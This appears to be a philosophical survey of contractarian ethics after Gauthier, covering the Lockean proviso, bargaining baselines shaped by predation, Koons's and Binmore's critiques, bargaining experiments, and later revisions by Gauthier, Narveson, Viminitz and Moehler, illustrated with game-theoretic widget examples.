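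With these numbers, Fighter does better to raid unless at least 694 of the producers would refuse. A producer who refuses gives up a tenth of a widget whenever Fighter picks him. His refusal changes Fighter's behaviour only if exactly 693 of the others would also refuse. Otherwise, either too few producers would refuse to deter Fighter, or enough would refuse without him.

Koons presents Kraus and Coleman's argument by considering two kinds of society. If almost everyone accepts unfair terms, some people do well by demanding them, and a lone refuser loses his deals with those people without reducing their number. If almost everyone refuses, each refuser could still gain by dealing with the few unjust people who remain, and would leave it to others to deter them. People will therefore gradually switch from refusing to accepting, and will have a reason to stop only when one more switch would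 cause a sharp rise in injustice.

Koons expresses the problem as a game in which two people each decide whether to refuse unfair terms. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person whose choices label the rows.

| | The other refuses unfair terms | The other accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unfair terms | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| Accept them | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gets 1 more by accepting, whatever the other does, because he can then deal with unjust people as well as fair ones. But if both accept, nothing deters the unjust, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 he would get if both refused.

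The unjust people don't appear in the table. Koons derived it from a game with four players. Two of them choose between refusing and accepting, and the other two choose between accepting unfair terms and demanding them. The conflict is milder with only three players, and the next table gives one player's payoff in that game.

| The other two players | Payoff from refusing unfair terms | Payoff from accepting them |
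|---|---|---|
| Both unjust | 0 | 1 |
| One unjust | 2 | 3 |
| Neither unjust | 5 | 5 |

If all three players refuse unfair terms, nobody gains by changing strategy, but nobody loses by starting to accept unfair terms either. Accepting becomes the better choice if there is even the slightest chance that another player will turn unjust. The outcome that Gauthier thought uniquely rational is therefore possible but unstable.

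Gauthier could fall back on his assumption that equally rational people must adopt the same disposition. Robert Goodin objected that equally rational people can have good reasons to concede different amounts. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Goodin pointed out that a poor person may accept a worse bargain because she would lose more by holding out. A producer who will starve without the extra tenth of a widget isn't reasoning badly when he takes it. In 1988 Gauthier admitted that if the appeal to equal rationality turned out to be a concealed moral appeal, he would have to give up much of his core argument.

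### Shunning people who accept unfair terms

The producers who accept Fighter's offer benefit from other people's refusals without contributing anything. Koons proposed penalizing them. Under his stricter version of narrow compliance, a person cooperates only if she gets at least a fair share and all her partners have the same strict disposition. She refuses to deal with unjust people or with anyone who would deal with them, as in a secondary boycott.

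This definition looks circular, because it mentions the disposition it defines. Koons avoids the circularity by defining the disposition in levels. The lowest level is Gauthier's narrow compliance. A person at the next level insists on a fair share and on partners who are at least narrowly compliant, a person at the level after that insists on partners who meet this higher standard, and so on. Someone with the strict disposition satisfies the requirement at every level.

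Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, had already described the same disposition under the name "Selfsame Co-operation". He wrote it in a logic programming language to show that two agents who each look for the disposition in the other can reach a decision without an endless regress. He also noted that the biologist John Maynard Smith had proposed a similar social contract, whose members treat anyone who won't help punish defectors as a defector.

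The strict disposition changes the incentives. In the three-person game, a player who starts accepting unfair terms while the other two refuse them now drops to 0 because the others shun him, whereas before he kept his 5 units. In the two-person game, each player gets 3 if both refuse and 2 if both accept. If only one refuses, he gets 0 and the other gets 1. Each player now does best by making the same choice as the other, and both are better off if that choice is to refuse.

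But a society in which people accept unfair terms can be just as stable. In the three-person game, two unjust players can go on exploiting a third, who gets 1 unit but would get nothing if he alone adopted the strict disposition. The repair therefore gives people a reason to preserve a society that insists on fair terms, but it doesn't give an isolated person a reason to start one. Two people can agree to begin together, but this would be much harder for a thousand producers who have never met.

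The strict disposition also rules out many good partners, because a strict person can't cooperate with someone who always insists on fair shares but will trade with people who don't. Danielson preferred a milder policy, reciprocal cooperation, under which people shun those who accept unfair terms but not those who merely fail to shun such people. Koons thought this policy wouldn't last. People would first stop shunning those who accept unfair terms, because shunning loses them partners and others would do it for them. They would then start to accept unfair terms themselves, and eventually some would demand them.

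Both policies require a lot of information. Gauthier assumed only that people are better than chance at recognising who keeps agreements. Under either policy, people also have to know whom their partners would deal with, and under the strict policy, whom their partners' partners would deal with. A fair-minded person who is mistakenly thought to tolerate raiders loses all her partners. Danielson acknowledged that nobody had yet tested reciprocal cooperation in a tournament against strategies designed to exploit it.

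### Choosing a standard of fairness

People could use the strict disposition to enforce almost any standard of fairness. Producers might shun anyone who accepts less than the proviso would give him, but a society could equally well shun anyone who refuses to give Fighter credit for what he could seize. Koons therefore treated the question of how people would settle on one standard as a coordination problem.

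In his simplest example, two people choose between two standards, each of which favours a different person. If they choose the same one, the person it favours gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they choose differently, they can't cooperate and both get nothing. So each would rather live under the other's favourite than under no common standard.

In such cases people often settle on whichever option stands out. In a variation on an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people who have to meet in New York but forgot to arrange a place might both try Times Square at noon. A standard can also stand out because people already use it. Hume's example was a crew of rowers who find a rhythm by trial and error and keep to it. Koons concluded that a society will tend to keep the idea of fairness it has inherited, however arbitrary it may look from outside. If the inherited standard gives credit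 for conquest, people have some reason to stay with it.

He thought that a lasting standard must also be simple enough to apply with limited information and stable enough that no trustworthy person would do better by leaving. Some people will always cheat undetected, and nobody can predict who will bear the losses. These losses may wipe out the gain of a member who gets very little from the arrangement. This favours a standard that makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, as Gauthier's bargaining rule does in simple cases.

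The standard still needs a baseline from which to measure gains. Someone who left the arrangement would have to fend for herself among people who might rob her, so stability seems to be a reason to use a baseline that includes predation. Koons called this baseline Hobbesian and the one without predation Lockean. He then considered Gauthier's argument that a baseline shaped by predation encourages people to prey on one another.

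He modeled the argument as a game, G4, in which two people each choose a baseline and decide whether to prey. The table covers the cases in which they choose the same baseline.

| | Lockean baseline | Hobbesian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither preys | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the first preys | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Only the second preys | 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Both prey | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

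Under the Lockean baseline, preying on a peaceful neighbour lowers a person's payoff from 3 to 2, because it takes effort and doesn't improve the terms of the bargain. Under the Hobbesian baseline, it raises the payoff from 3 to 4, so both people prey on each other and end up with 2 each. People who foresee this would seem to have a selfish reason to choose the Lockean baseline.

Koons found a flaw in this reasoning, which assumes that the baseline in the Hobbesian column reflects what people have actually done to one another. A society could instead calculate what each person would end up with in a fight, based on native strength, talents and weaknesses, and ignore whatever people have put into attack or defence. Nobody could then improve his terms by raiding or arming himself. This purely hypothetical baseline would remove the incentive to prey on others, just as the proviso does, while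 still favouring the strong.

Suppose that a bare-handed raid would leave Fighter and Producer with 2.5 widgets each, so they agree on 5 each. Fighter could buy a club for half a widget, and a raid with the club would leave him with 3.5 and Producer with 1.5. If the baseline counts the club, Fighter's share of the 10 widgets rises to 6, so he buys it. If the baseline counts only his bare hands, buying the club would waste half a widget, because his share would stay at 5. Fighter stays peaceful under this second baseline, but Producer gets 5 widgets instead of the 6 he would get under the proviso.

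This is a serious objection to Gauthier's argument about incentives, because a society can stop rewarding acts of predation while still rewarding the ability to prey. Gauthier needs some other reason to ignore that ability, and a strong person has no self-interested reason to supply one.

The hypothetical baseline is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a standard be easy to apply. Skill at raiding comes partly from practice, so people would have to separate Fighter's natural strength from his training. They would also have to agree on how a fight would go between people who had never prepared for one. However, the proviso also requires estimates of what people would have in one another's absence.

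The baseline also loses some of the support it had from stability. Someone who has weapons would keep them if she left the arrangement, so she will compare its terms with what she can take with them. The bare-handed baseline describes her real alternative only if people adopt it before anyone arms.

### When the weak combine

The cases so far have mostly involved one predator and one victim. In Koons's game G5, a strong but unproductive person faces two weak but productive people. A Hobbesian baseline may leave the two producers worse off than they would be without her. It would then be in their interest to join forces and kill her or lock her up.

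Once the two producers negotiate as a unit, there are three possible results. If everyone accepts the Lockean baseline, the strong person gets 2 and each producer gets 3. If everyone accepts the Hobbesian baseline, she gets 3 and they get 1 each. If the two sides insist on different baselines, the producers cooperate without her and get 2 each, while she gets nothing. The producers can therefore safely refuse the Hobbesian baseline, since they do better without her than they would under it. She then accepts the Lockean baseline because she would rather have 2 than nothing.

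Koons concluded that the producers succeed because they can do without the strong person, so she can't expect them to accept less than they would get from an agreement that left her out. With the numbers in G5, that limit guarantees them 2 each. It doesn't explain why they should have the 3 that the Lockean baseline gives them. Their success therefore gives no support to that baseline in particular, though it looks like the self-interested defence of the proviso that Gauthier wanted.

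He therefore kept the Hobbesian baseline and changed the rule for what each person may claim. The calculation starts with each possible pair of people, who bargain from what they would have in a fight. In a group of three, each may claim only what leaves the other two at least as well off as they would be as a pair. The same method extends to larger groups. According to Koons, Gauthier adopted this limit on claims in two replies to his critics, though he did not adopt the Hobbesian baseline.

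In a large society, the limit means that the choice of baseline makes little difference to anyone's share. Koons assumed that each additional member adds less to what the group can produce. If a thousand people already cooperate, one more can claim only the small amount that his joining adds, and the outcome is close to that of a competitive market. The choice of baseline still matters in small groups, and wherever the others can't exclude the predator. If the strong person in G5 could defeat both producers together, she would have no reason to accept 2.

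Weak people who can combine against a strong one can also combine against someone weaker than themselves. In another of Koons's examples, three people can choose between a scheme that gives them 2 units each and one that gives the first two 3 each and the third 1.5. Each would have nothing alone, but any two could make 1 unit each by working together. If all three bargain separately, each can claim up to 4 units, and the fair result under the bargaining rule is 2 each.

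Now suppose that the first two commit themselves to each other before talking to the third. Because they can count on each other, each one's baseline rises from 0 to 1, and the most each can claim rises from 4 to 5. Under the equal scheme, each of them would gain only 1 of a possible 4 units. Under the unequal scheme, each would gain half of the possible 4, and the third person would gain three eighths of what he could. The smallest relative gain is now larger under the unequal scheme, so the rule that had selected equal shares now selects 3, 3 and 1.5, even though nobody has raided anyone.

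Koons considered whether self-interested people would ban such coalitions. They might if they feared being outside the next majority. But in a society deeply divided by religion or language, members of a dominant group may expect to stay dominant. He concluded only that a just disposition can be a rational choice under favourable conditions.

### Giving back what predation took

In *The Gauthier Enterprise* (1988), Buchanan rejected the lesson Gauthier drew from the masters and slaves. Uzan-Milofsky reports that he thought people are slaves only because they can't enforce better terms, and that a contractarian has no standpoint from which to correct this before bargaining begins. If the masters must give up their gains beforehand, they lose them without having agreed to it. Buchanan asked whether earlier violations of fairness could justify new ones.

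Gauthier replied that leaving past injustice uncorrected makes present arrangements unstable. The dispute is then about what victims will tolerate rather than what is fair. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes Gauthier as calling it irrational to be disposed to make "unproductive transfers". Such a transfer creates no new goods and isn't part of an exchange. The 4 units that B hands over in Buchanan's disarmament contract would be an example.

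Harman objected that these payments can bring security to the person who makes them, since a transfer may keep a weaker party peaceful when he would otherwise attack. Goodin asked why a purely rational egoist should care that a bargain began in coercion. If it leaves her better off than she would be without it, she has the same reason to keep it as any other bargain. He wrote that the argument depends on "moral offence, not rational miscalculation".

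Uzan-Milofsky agrees with most of this but partly defends Gauthier, arguing that Gauthier did not need to show that resentment is rational. If people who feel cheated tend to break agreements, anyone who wants an agreement to last has a selfish reason to remove the causes of resentment. This argument is sensible, but it gives a reason to protect only victims who feel resentment and can act on it. It also makes the baseline depend on what people happen to resent, which may not match what the proviso forbids.

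Danielson accepted that the baseline should include people's rights over their own persons, but he thought they should bargain over property. In his example, Jim builds himself a house, which leaves Bob, who is homeless, no worse off than before. But if Jim's ownership becomes part of the baseline, it may prevent them from later agreeing on public housing, which would have suited Bob better.

Gauthier conceded that some people would end up worse off than if everyone had negotiated over everything except personal rights. He replied that they would still be better off than with no interaction, and that removing property from the baseline would make the agreement less stable. Bob has little reason to be satisfied with the first point, because he will decide which baseline to accept by comparing the bargains that different baselines lead to, not by considering how he would have lived without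 Jim.

Buchanan still doubted that voluntary cooperation could survive in large groups. Gauthier answered that his theory needs only widespread compliance, not universal, and that people would pay their taxes voluntarily if most others did and the government spent the money well. Uzan-Milofsky sides with Buchanan and expects people to stop paying when nobody would notice, a difficulty the thousand producers also face.

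### How people bargain and steal in experiments

Several of these arguments depend on how people behave. Buchanan and Koons expected terms to reflect what people could get without an agreement, and Gauthier expected people to resist terms that rest on coercion. Laboratory experiments can test how strongly a baseline affects the settlements people reach.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had volunteers divide sums of money with different opponents. The experimenters randomly drew the amount each person would receive if the pair failed to agree. These amounts were unequal and changed from round to round, and both bargainers knew them. In one version, the bargainers each made a single demand simultaneously, as in Nash's theory. In the other, they could bargain more freely.

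The standard theories predict that a one-unit change in either side's baseline shifts half a unit between the two sides, which is the rule Producer and Fighter have followed throughout. Anbarci and Feltovich found that people responded only about half as strongly. This held for both ways of bargaining, in early and late rounds, and when the stakes changed moderately.

If Producer and Fighter behaved like these volunteers, they would divide their 10 widgets 5.5 to 4.5 from the non-interaction baseline, instead of the 6 to 4 that the theory predicts. If the baseline included Fighter's threat to kill, he would get 5.25 widgets instead of the predicted 5.5. Including the threat would gain him 0.75 widgets, half the predicted 1.5.

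A weak response to the baseline makes predation less rewarding but doesn't support the proviso. The volunteers discounted everyone's baseline, including the baselines of people who had harmed nobody, so Producer would lose some of the advantage that the proviso is meant to protect. No one in the experiment got a better baseline by taking something from the other bargainer. A direct test of the proviso would have to compare baselines that people had seized with equally high ones that they had acquired innocently.

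In a follow-up study, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made people work for their baselines by setting each person's no-agreement payment according to performance on a simple, repetitive task. In about a quarter of the rounds, one bargainer would receive more than half of the total if the talks failed, so an equal split would have cost that person money. People came close to the predicted response only in those rounds, and only when they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. In the other conditions they still gave up some of their advantage, and they seem to have been drawn towards an equal split.

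The tendency to divide equally may protect Producer as long as Fighter could seize less than half of what they would make together. But if Fighter could seize 6 of the 10 widgets, an equal split would leave him worse off than raiding, and people in that position pressed their advantage hardest.

Face-to-face contact may strengthen the pull toward equal division. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which pairs had to negotiate in person and sign a record of the result. Without an agreement, one person would have received about four fifths of the money or more, and the other little or nothing. Many pairs still divided the money equally, although the favoured person lost a large sum by agreeing. In a later experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer found that people used a strong position only when they thought they had earned it and the instructions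 made clear that using it was acceptable, and that the instructions had the larger effect.

Anbarci and Feltovich found that their volunteers responded only weakly to the baseline. They showed that standard models of people who care only about their own payoffs can't explain this, even if the models allow for risk aversion, but a simple model in which people also care about others' payoffs can. Their volunteers were therefore not the ideally rational egoists whom Gauthier and Buchanan described. Such an egoist, if one existed, might follow the baseline exactly, and experiments with generous volunteers can't show otherwise. The results do bear on Gauthier's hope of giving actual people a reason to keep fair terms, because many people seem to have an unselfish reason already.

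*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson 2010) reports an experiment in which people specialised and traded but could also freely take one another's goods, with no outside authority to enforce ownership. Some groups still came to respect property when their members saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit by not stealing, and showed by their conduct that they meant it. Results tended to be worse when the experimenters made private means of protection available.

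These groups provide some support for Gauthier's view that people can restrain themselves for the sake of future cooperation. They also show how much such restraint depends on persuasion and on a group small enough for members to watch one another. Respect for property took hold in some groups and not in others, so the prospect of mutual gain was not enough by itself to produce it.

Experimental evidence gives less support to the coalition of producers in G5. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, gave each participant a stock of goods to use for earning money, plundering others or guarding against plunder. Participants could form groups and pool their resources in one treatment but not in another. Groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. A group that can defend its members can also raid outsiders, which is the danger Koons saw in coalitions.

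How people behave in these settings also depends on where they come from. The economist Matthias Sutter and his colleagues ran an experiment on theft and protection with people from several countries. Participants from places with more trust or a stronger sense of safety were more likely to refrain from theft at the start, and they put more of their resources into production. Those from countries with better political institutions were more willing to pay for protection through compulsory taxes. The participants seem to have brought habits they learned under law into the laboratory, whereas Gauthier's bargainers have to find a reason for restraint before any law exists.

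## Defences, revisions and rejections from 1993 to 2018

Buchanan had complained that a contractarian has no standpoint from which to correct people's holdings before they bargain. The economist Ken Binmore built a similar idea into a general theory of the social contract. Like Gauthier, he wanted a morality that self-interested people would accept, but he thought Gauthier was wrong about what such people can agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* counts both Binmore and Gauthier among the sceptics about moral reasons. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1*, Binmore (1994) found logical weaknesses in the accounts of cooperation given by Gauthier, Nozick, Rousseau and Kant.

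### Binmore on agreements that police themselves

The objection to the proviso goes back to a working paper by Binmore (1988), *Social Contract II*. He understood why Gauthier wanted his conditions on the initial bargaining position, but found the arguments for them ad hoc. He was also uncomfortable with the idea that a theorist can choose the baseline at all. He thought a full description of the bargaining situation should leave only one possible starting point.

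Binmore's main reason is that no outside authority enforces a society's most basic rules, so nobody will make a person follow a rule he would gain by breaking. He concluded that people can agree only on a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which each person is doing the best he can, given what the others do. Silence by both prisoners is not an equilibrium when they meet only once, because each would gain by confessing.

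Gauthier had relied on constrained maximizers to get around this. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, asked what evidence there is for inner commitments that other people can detect. He pointed out that nearly all experimental subjects defect after playing the prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times.

People do cooperate, and Binmore followed Hume in explaining this by reciprocity. If Producer and Fighter expect to deal with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future, neither will cheat, because cheating would lose them the other's cooperation. Game theorists proved in the 1950s that a very wide range of arrangements can be equilibria in such a relationship, including any that both parties prefer to the one they have. The parties still have to choose one, and Binmore thought that a sense of fairness evolved for this purpose.

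Before people start looking for a better arrangement, they are already living under some arrangement, and Binmore measured everyone's gains from there. He called this existing state of affairs the "state of nature", although it may be a working society with laws and property. Its members divide the gains from improving it so that

Producer's gain ÷ Producer's worth = Fighter's gain ÷ Fighter's worth,

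where "worth" is a weight that reflects how deserving their society takes each of them to be.

Suppose that Fighter's grandfather seized most of Producer's family workshop. Fighter now makes 5 widgets and Producer makes 1, and they could make 10 together. If their society gives them equal weight, each gains 2, so Fighter ends with 7 and Producer with 3. Binmore's rule, unlike the proviso, doesn't require them to ask how Fighter came by his 5 widgets, so Fighter still benefits from his grandfather's seizure.

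A society that disapproved of the seizure could use the weights to compensate Producer, counting him as three times as worthy as Fighter. Producer would then gain 3 widgets and Fighter 1, leaving Producer with 4 and Fighter with 6. But Binmore expected social evolution to change the weights until the fair division matched the one Nash's rule would produce from the same starting point. In this example, the weights would become equal and Producer's total would gradually fall back to 3.

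Mutual consent is even less use to Producer once the parties can make no further joint gains. If they already produce 10 widgets and Fighter holds 9, any change that helps Producer hurts Fighter, who will refuse it. Binmore admitted that such conclusions sound "more than a little Panglossian", but he thought them inevitable for anyone who treats morality as an art of the possible.

Binmore thought that what people hold is not always secure. An arrangement is an equilibrium only if those who do badly under it can't do better by upsetting it, and he asked why people without property should respect owners' rights if they have the power to challenge them. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argued that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, not as a substitute for it. Some foraging societies share food by what anthropologists call tolerated stealing. If a woman thinks a man has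 more than his fair share, she may grab some of it, and he can't resist if the rest of the group agrees with her.

When the man has killed the animal himself, the proviso would forbid her to take the meat, because she gains by leaving him worse off than he would be without her. On Binmore's account, her taking it helps keep the arrangement fair. Gauthier would undo an old conquest and forbid the foragers' theft, whereas Binmore lets each stand as long as nobody has both the power and the motive to reverse it.

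### What happens while the parties are still talking

None of this led Binmore to adopt the threat baseline. Gauthier had dismissed threats as idle because rational bargainers never carry them out. Binmore replied that a threat that works is never carried out but can still determine the terms. His own objection to Nash's theory of threats was that it assumes the parties can bind themselves. He wrote that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". Someone who wants others to believe he will act against his interest needs some mechanism that will make him do so.

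Binmore therefore preferred a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which nobody has to be bound. Two people take turns making offers until one of them accepts, and both lose something with every delay. If each round of delay reduces the surplus to 90 per cent of its previous value, the proposer has to offer the other person 90 per cent of what that person would get by waiting to make the next offer. The proposer's share, x, is then given by x = 1 − 0.9x, so it is about 53 per cent. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and two equally patient people split the surplus in half. If one of them is less patient, he gets less.

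The surplus in this model is measured from the impasse point, Binmore's term for what the parties receive while still negotiating. He distinguished it from the exit point, which is what they would get if one of them abandoned the talks for good. In a wage dispute, the impasse point is what workers and owners live on during a strike, and the exit point is what they would get if the workers all found other jobs. Labour economists had usually taken the exit point as the baseline. Binmore argued that, unless people can commit themselves, the exit point only sets a minimum each must receive.

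This makes a large difference to Fighter. Suppose he and Producer work separately and peacefully while they talk, with Fighter making 2 widgets and Producer making 4. Suppose also that Fighter could break off the talks and raid.

| What Fighter would have by raiding | What Producer would have | Division if raiding is the baseline (Producer and Fighter) | Division if raiding is only an exit (Producer and Fighter) |
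|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 3 and 7 | 5.5 and 4.5 |

In the first row, Fighter's power to raid gains him nothing, because he would get 4 widgets anyway and only 2.5 by walking out. In the second row, Producer has to match what Fighter could get by leaving but owes him no share of the surplus above that. Buchanan argues that the baseline must include predation because predation would really happen. His argument therefore needs the extra premise that predation would continue during the talks.

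Binmore's distinction leads to the same division as the proviso in the first row without any ban on predation, but only because the two began at peace. If Fighter is already raiding and will continue until they reach a deal, the impasse point is 2.5 each and they will settle on 5 each.

Even after the parties agree, they have to get from the old arrangement to the new one without trusting each other. Binmore described a firm whose workers and managers would both gain if they gave up some entrenched practices. Suppose the workers now have 4 units and the managers 2, and they agree to move to 6 and 4. If they move in step, through 4.5 and 2.5 and then 5 and 3, the workers are always 2 units ahead, so neither side can gain by stopping halfway and reopening the talks. But if the workers gave up their privileges first and the position became 3 and 5, the managers could insist on a new bargain,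 which would give the workers 4 and the managers 6.

The same reasoning applies to Gauthier's masters, who were supposed to give up the gains of slavery before bargaining. A master who does so weakens his position in every later negotiation, with no assurance of anything in return. On Binmore's view, he might free his slaves in stages as part of a bargain, but self-interest would not lead him to free them first and bargain afterwards.

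### Gauthier's revision of 2013

By 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several important parts of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), although he still wanted to base morality on agreement. He published a revised version in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), an article in *Ethics* that marked the book's twenty-fifth anniversary.

Gauthier's main change was to his account of rationality. He gave up the idea that maximizing explains what rational people do when they cooperate, which had been the basis of constrained maximization. He held that it can't be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get if they acted together. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. In Gauthier's revised account, rational agents do their part to reach a fair, Pareto-optimal outcome as long as they expect the others to do the same.

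Two prisoners who reason this way stay silent because each will then serve 2 years instead of 5. Neither has to show that silence is his own best reply to the other, or that a cooperative disposition will pay in the long run. This removes the old puzzle of why a constrained maximizer should serve an extra year once his partner trusts him. It won't satisfy Binmore, who holds that the parties can't agree on an outcome that each would gain by deserting.

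Gauthier replaced minimax relative concession with maximin proportionate gain, a rule for dividing gains that "makes the least proportion of potential gain as great as possible". A person who concedes a quarter of his potential gain receives three quarters of it, so minimising the largest concession is the same as maximising the smallest proportion of gain. Producer and Fighter still each get half of their potential gains, whichever baseline they start from.

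The rule still needs a baseline, and Gauthier kept the proviso. His new principle of rationality could not have replaced it, because any division of all 10 widgets between Producer and Fighter is Pareto-optimal, even one that gives Fighter 9. If raiding would leave Fighter with 4.5 widgets and Producer with 0.5, the principle rules out the raid, since both could do better by cooperating. But it equally allows a division that gives Producer 3 and Fighter 7, which results from bargaining from the raid, and one that gives Producer 6 and Fighter 4, which results from bargaining from the proviso's baseline.

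The proviso needs some other support, and in 2013 Gauthier relied on the idea that each of us may demand that society justify the claims it makes on us. The test is which terms we would accept if we could choose them together with everyone else, though such a choice is impossible. He wanted the parties to agree on common principles for resolving their conflicts, and he did not want their shares to depend on how well they could threaten one another. *A Society of Individuals* (2016), published in the journal *Dialogue*, examined what such a society would be like.

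Everyone is still supposed to benefit, but self-interest alone no longer justifies the proviso. Fighter could benefit from many sets of terms, and he has a reason to choose those that ignore his skill at raiding only if he already wants terms he could justify to Producer. That desire separates contractualists from contractarians, and a Fighter who lacks it has no more reason to accept the proviso than before. The revision makes the theory more coherent, in that its account of reasons now matches its account of fairness, but the theory can no longer persuade the sceptic it was written for.

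### Narveson on agreeing to the proviso

Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher who also wrote in *Dialogue* in 2016, made the proviso the content of the social contract. Gauthier needed it to hold before anyone bargained, so he had to justify it without appealing to the bargain. In Narveson's version, people who can harm one another agree not to, each in return for the same restraint from the rest.

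This answers Lehning's complaint that a contractarian should not have to assume rights that nobody has agreed to. It also makes the proviso easy to accept for people who are about equally dangerous, since each gives up little and gains safety. Fighter is harder to persuade, because he would lose half a widget under a bare promise of mutual restraint.

Fighter might still agree to peace if he looks further ahead. Once he and Producer are at peace, they can bargain about working together, and from a starting point of 4 widgets for Producer and 2 for Fighter, they will settle on 6 and 4. Fighter then ends with 4 widgets instead of 2.5. But he can see that he would get 5 by refusing to make peace first and bargaining over everything at once, with the raid as the starting point. Narveson's contract therefore protects Producer only if the parties settle predation separately from cooperation, and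 Fighter has a selfish reason to settle them together.

### Viminitz and the problem of rival commitments

Viminitz, in a paper in the same journal that year, saw no good reason to keep predation out of the bargain. Gauthier allowed people to bring their unequal strength and intelligence to the bargaining, and Viminitz held that the ability to harm is one more thing they bring. He argued that leaving it out imports a moral intuition into a theory that was supposed to do without any.

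A defender of the proviso can point out that Producer's skill raises his own baseline without changing Fighter's, while Fighter's threat works by lowering Producer's. Viminitz can accept this difference and still ask why it should matter to someone who cares only about his own widgets. Gauthier's answer, which appealed to self-interest, was that rewarding predation invites more of it, but Koons had shown that a society can remove that incentive and still give the strong better terms.

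Viminitz also replied to Gauthier's claim that the predator's threat is unreal because carrying it out would benefit nobody. He argued that a person can make a threat credible by committing himself to it in advance. If Fighter arranges matters so that he will have to kill Producer unless they agree, it no longer helps Producer to point out that Fighter would regret the killing.

Producer can use the same device. Before Fighter commits himself, Producer could commit to refusing anything less than 6 widgets, which amounts to making himself narrowly compliant. Suppose Fighter can commit to killing Producer unless he gets 5.5 widgets, each must decide without knowing what the other has done, and they settle on 5 each if neither commits.

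| | Fighter commits to kill | Fighter makes no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Producer commits to refuse | 0 and 1 | 6 and 4 |
| Producer makes no commitment | 4.5 and 5.5 | 5 and 5 |

Each does best to commit himself if the other hasn't, and to stay flexible if the other has. In one stable outcome Fighter's threat succeeds, and in the other Producer's refusal does. Their strength doesn't determine which outcome occurs. If they choose at random, with odds that give neither a reason to change, Producer commits himself one time in seven and Fighter two times in eleven. They average about 4.9 widgets each, and Fighter kills Producer about once in forty times.

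The outcome depends mostly on who commits himself first and makes sure that the other knows. The first to do so could also demand much more than the table allows. Producer would have nothing if Fighter carried out his threat, so a firmly committed Fighter could demand 9.9 of the 10 widgets. If Producer committed himself first, he could demand nearly 7.5, since Fighter can get only 2.5 by raiding. Binmore made the same point about a game in which one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and gets practically everything.

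Viminitz's argument about commitment therefore doesn't lead to the threat baseline, which requires both parties to be bound by their threats yet free to split the surplus evenly afterwards. If people can bind themselves at will, they have no reason to stop at threats and leave the division open. If they can't, Fighter's threat is a bluff again, and so is Producer's refusal whenever accepting would leave him better off.

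People can sometimes bind themselves by staking a reputation or by putting the decision in someone else's hands, and these means don't always favour the stronger party. For example, Producer might belong to a guild that expels anyone who pays off raiders. He runs the greater risk, though, because if both sides commit, he loses his life, while Fighter ends up with 3 fewer widgets than if he had given way. The problem of rival commitments weakens the case for counting threats, but it doesn't support a baseline of 4 and 2 in particular.

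### Moehler's guaranteed minimum

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), the philosopher Michael Moehler accepted that bargaining power would influence the terms of an agreement and asked what would keep it stable. His theory has two levels. People whose moral views overlap enough can settle their disputes by their existing conventions. Otherwise, they need a second morality that relies only on their interest in living together peacefully. In his later book *Contractarianism*, Moehler argues that under certain conditions only a purely instrumental morality of this kind can secure lasting cooperation.

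At this second level, if the parties fail to agree, they settle their conflict by violence, which gives the strong an advantage. Moehler left this advantage in place rather than using the proviso to remove it. His rule guarantees each person enough to meet her basic needs, if there is enough to go round, and divides anything above that level according to people's relative bargaining power. He had earlier called this rule the stabilized Nash bargaining solution.

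Suppose a fight would leave Fighter with 6 widgets and Producer with none. Nash's rule divides the remaining 4 equally, so Fighter gets 8 and Producer gets 2. If a person needs 3 widgets to live, Producer can't survive on his share and has little to lose by breaking the agreement. Moehler's rule gives him at least 3, so he can keep the agreement and survive. Fighter then gets at most 7, which is still more than the 6 he would get by fighting.

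The proviso would never let Producer's baseline fall below the 4 widgets he could make alone, however little he needed. Moehler's minimum does not depend on what he could make alone, so it may leave him worse off than if he had never met Fighter. But it also protects someone who could make nothing by herself, whom the proviso would allow others to ignore.

Whether Fighter has a selfish reason to grant the minimum depends on how much he could take. If he could get 8 of the 10 widgets by fighting, granting Producer the minimum of 3 would leave him with at most 7. He would then do better to fight, unless he has to worry about what comes afterwards. Moehler follows Hobbes in assuming that he does, because people are roughly equal by nature and even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. He finds a similar idea in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges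 Socrates to refute the common view that people agree to moral rules because they are typically not strong enough to dominate one another entirely.

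## Agents able to take before they bargain, and the case of advanced AI

Moehler's argument depends on the weakest person being able to kill the strongest. Gauthier considered what happens when better technology removes that danger. Near the end of his chapter on the proviso, he conceded that people with superior technology can often violate the proviso and still get their victims to cooperate, and he advised the victims to cooperate.

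He called this acquiescence, as distinct from compliance with terms people accept willingly. People acquiesce when the terms rest on a coerced baseline but refusing them would leave them even worse off.

Suppose Fighter gets a gun, and a raid would now bring him 6 widgets and leave Producer with none. Fair terms would give Fighter only 4, so he rejects them. If Producer insists on fair terms, he ends up with nothing. If he accepts the result of a raid as the starting point for bargaining, they divide the other 4 widgets equally and Producer gets 2. Narrow compliance was meant to protect Producer, but here it would leave him with nothing, so Gauthier was right to advise against it.

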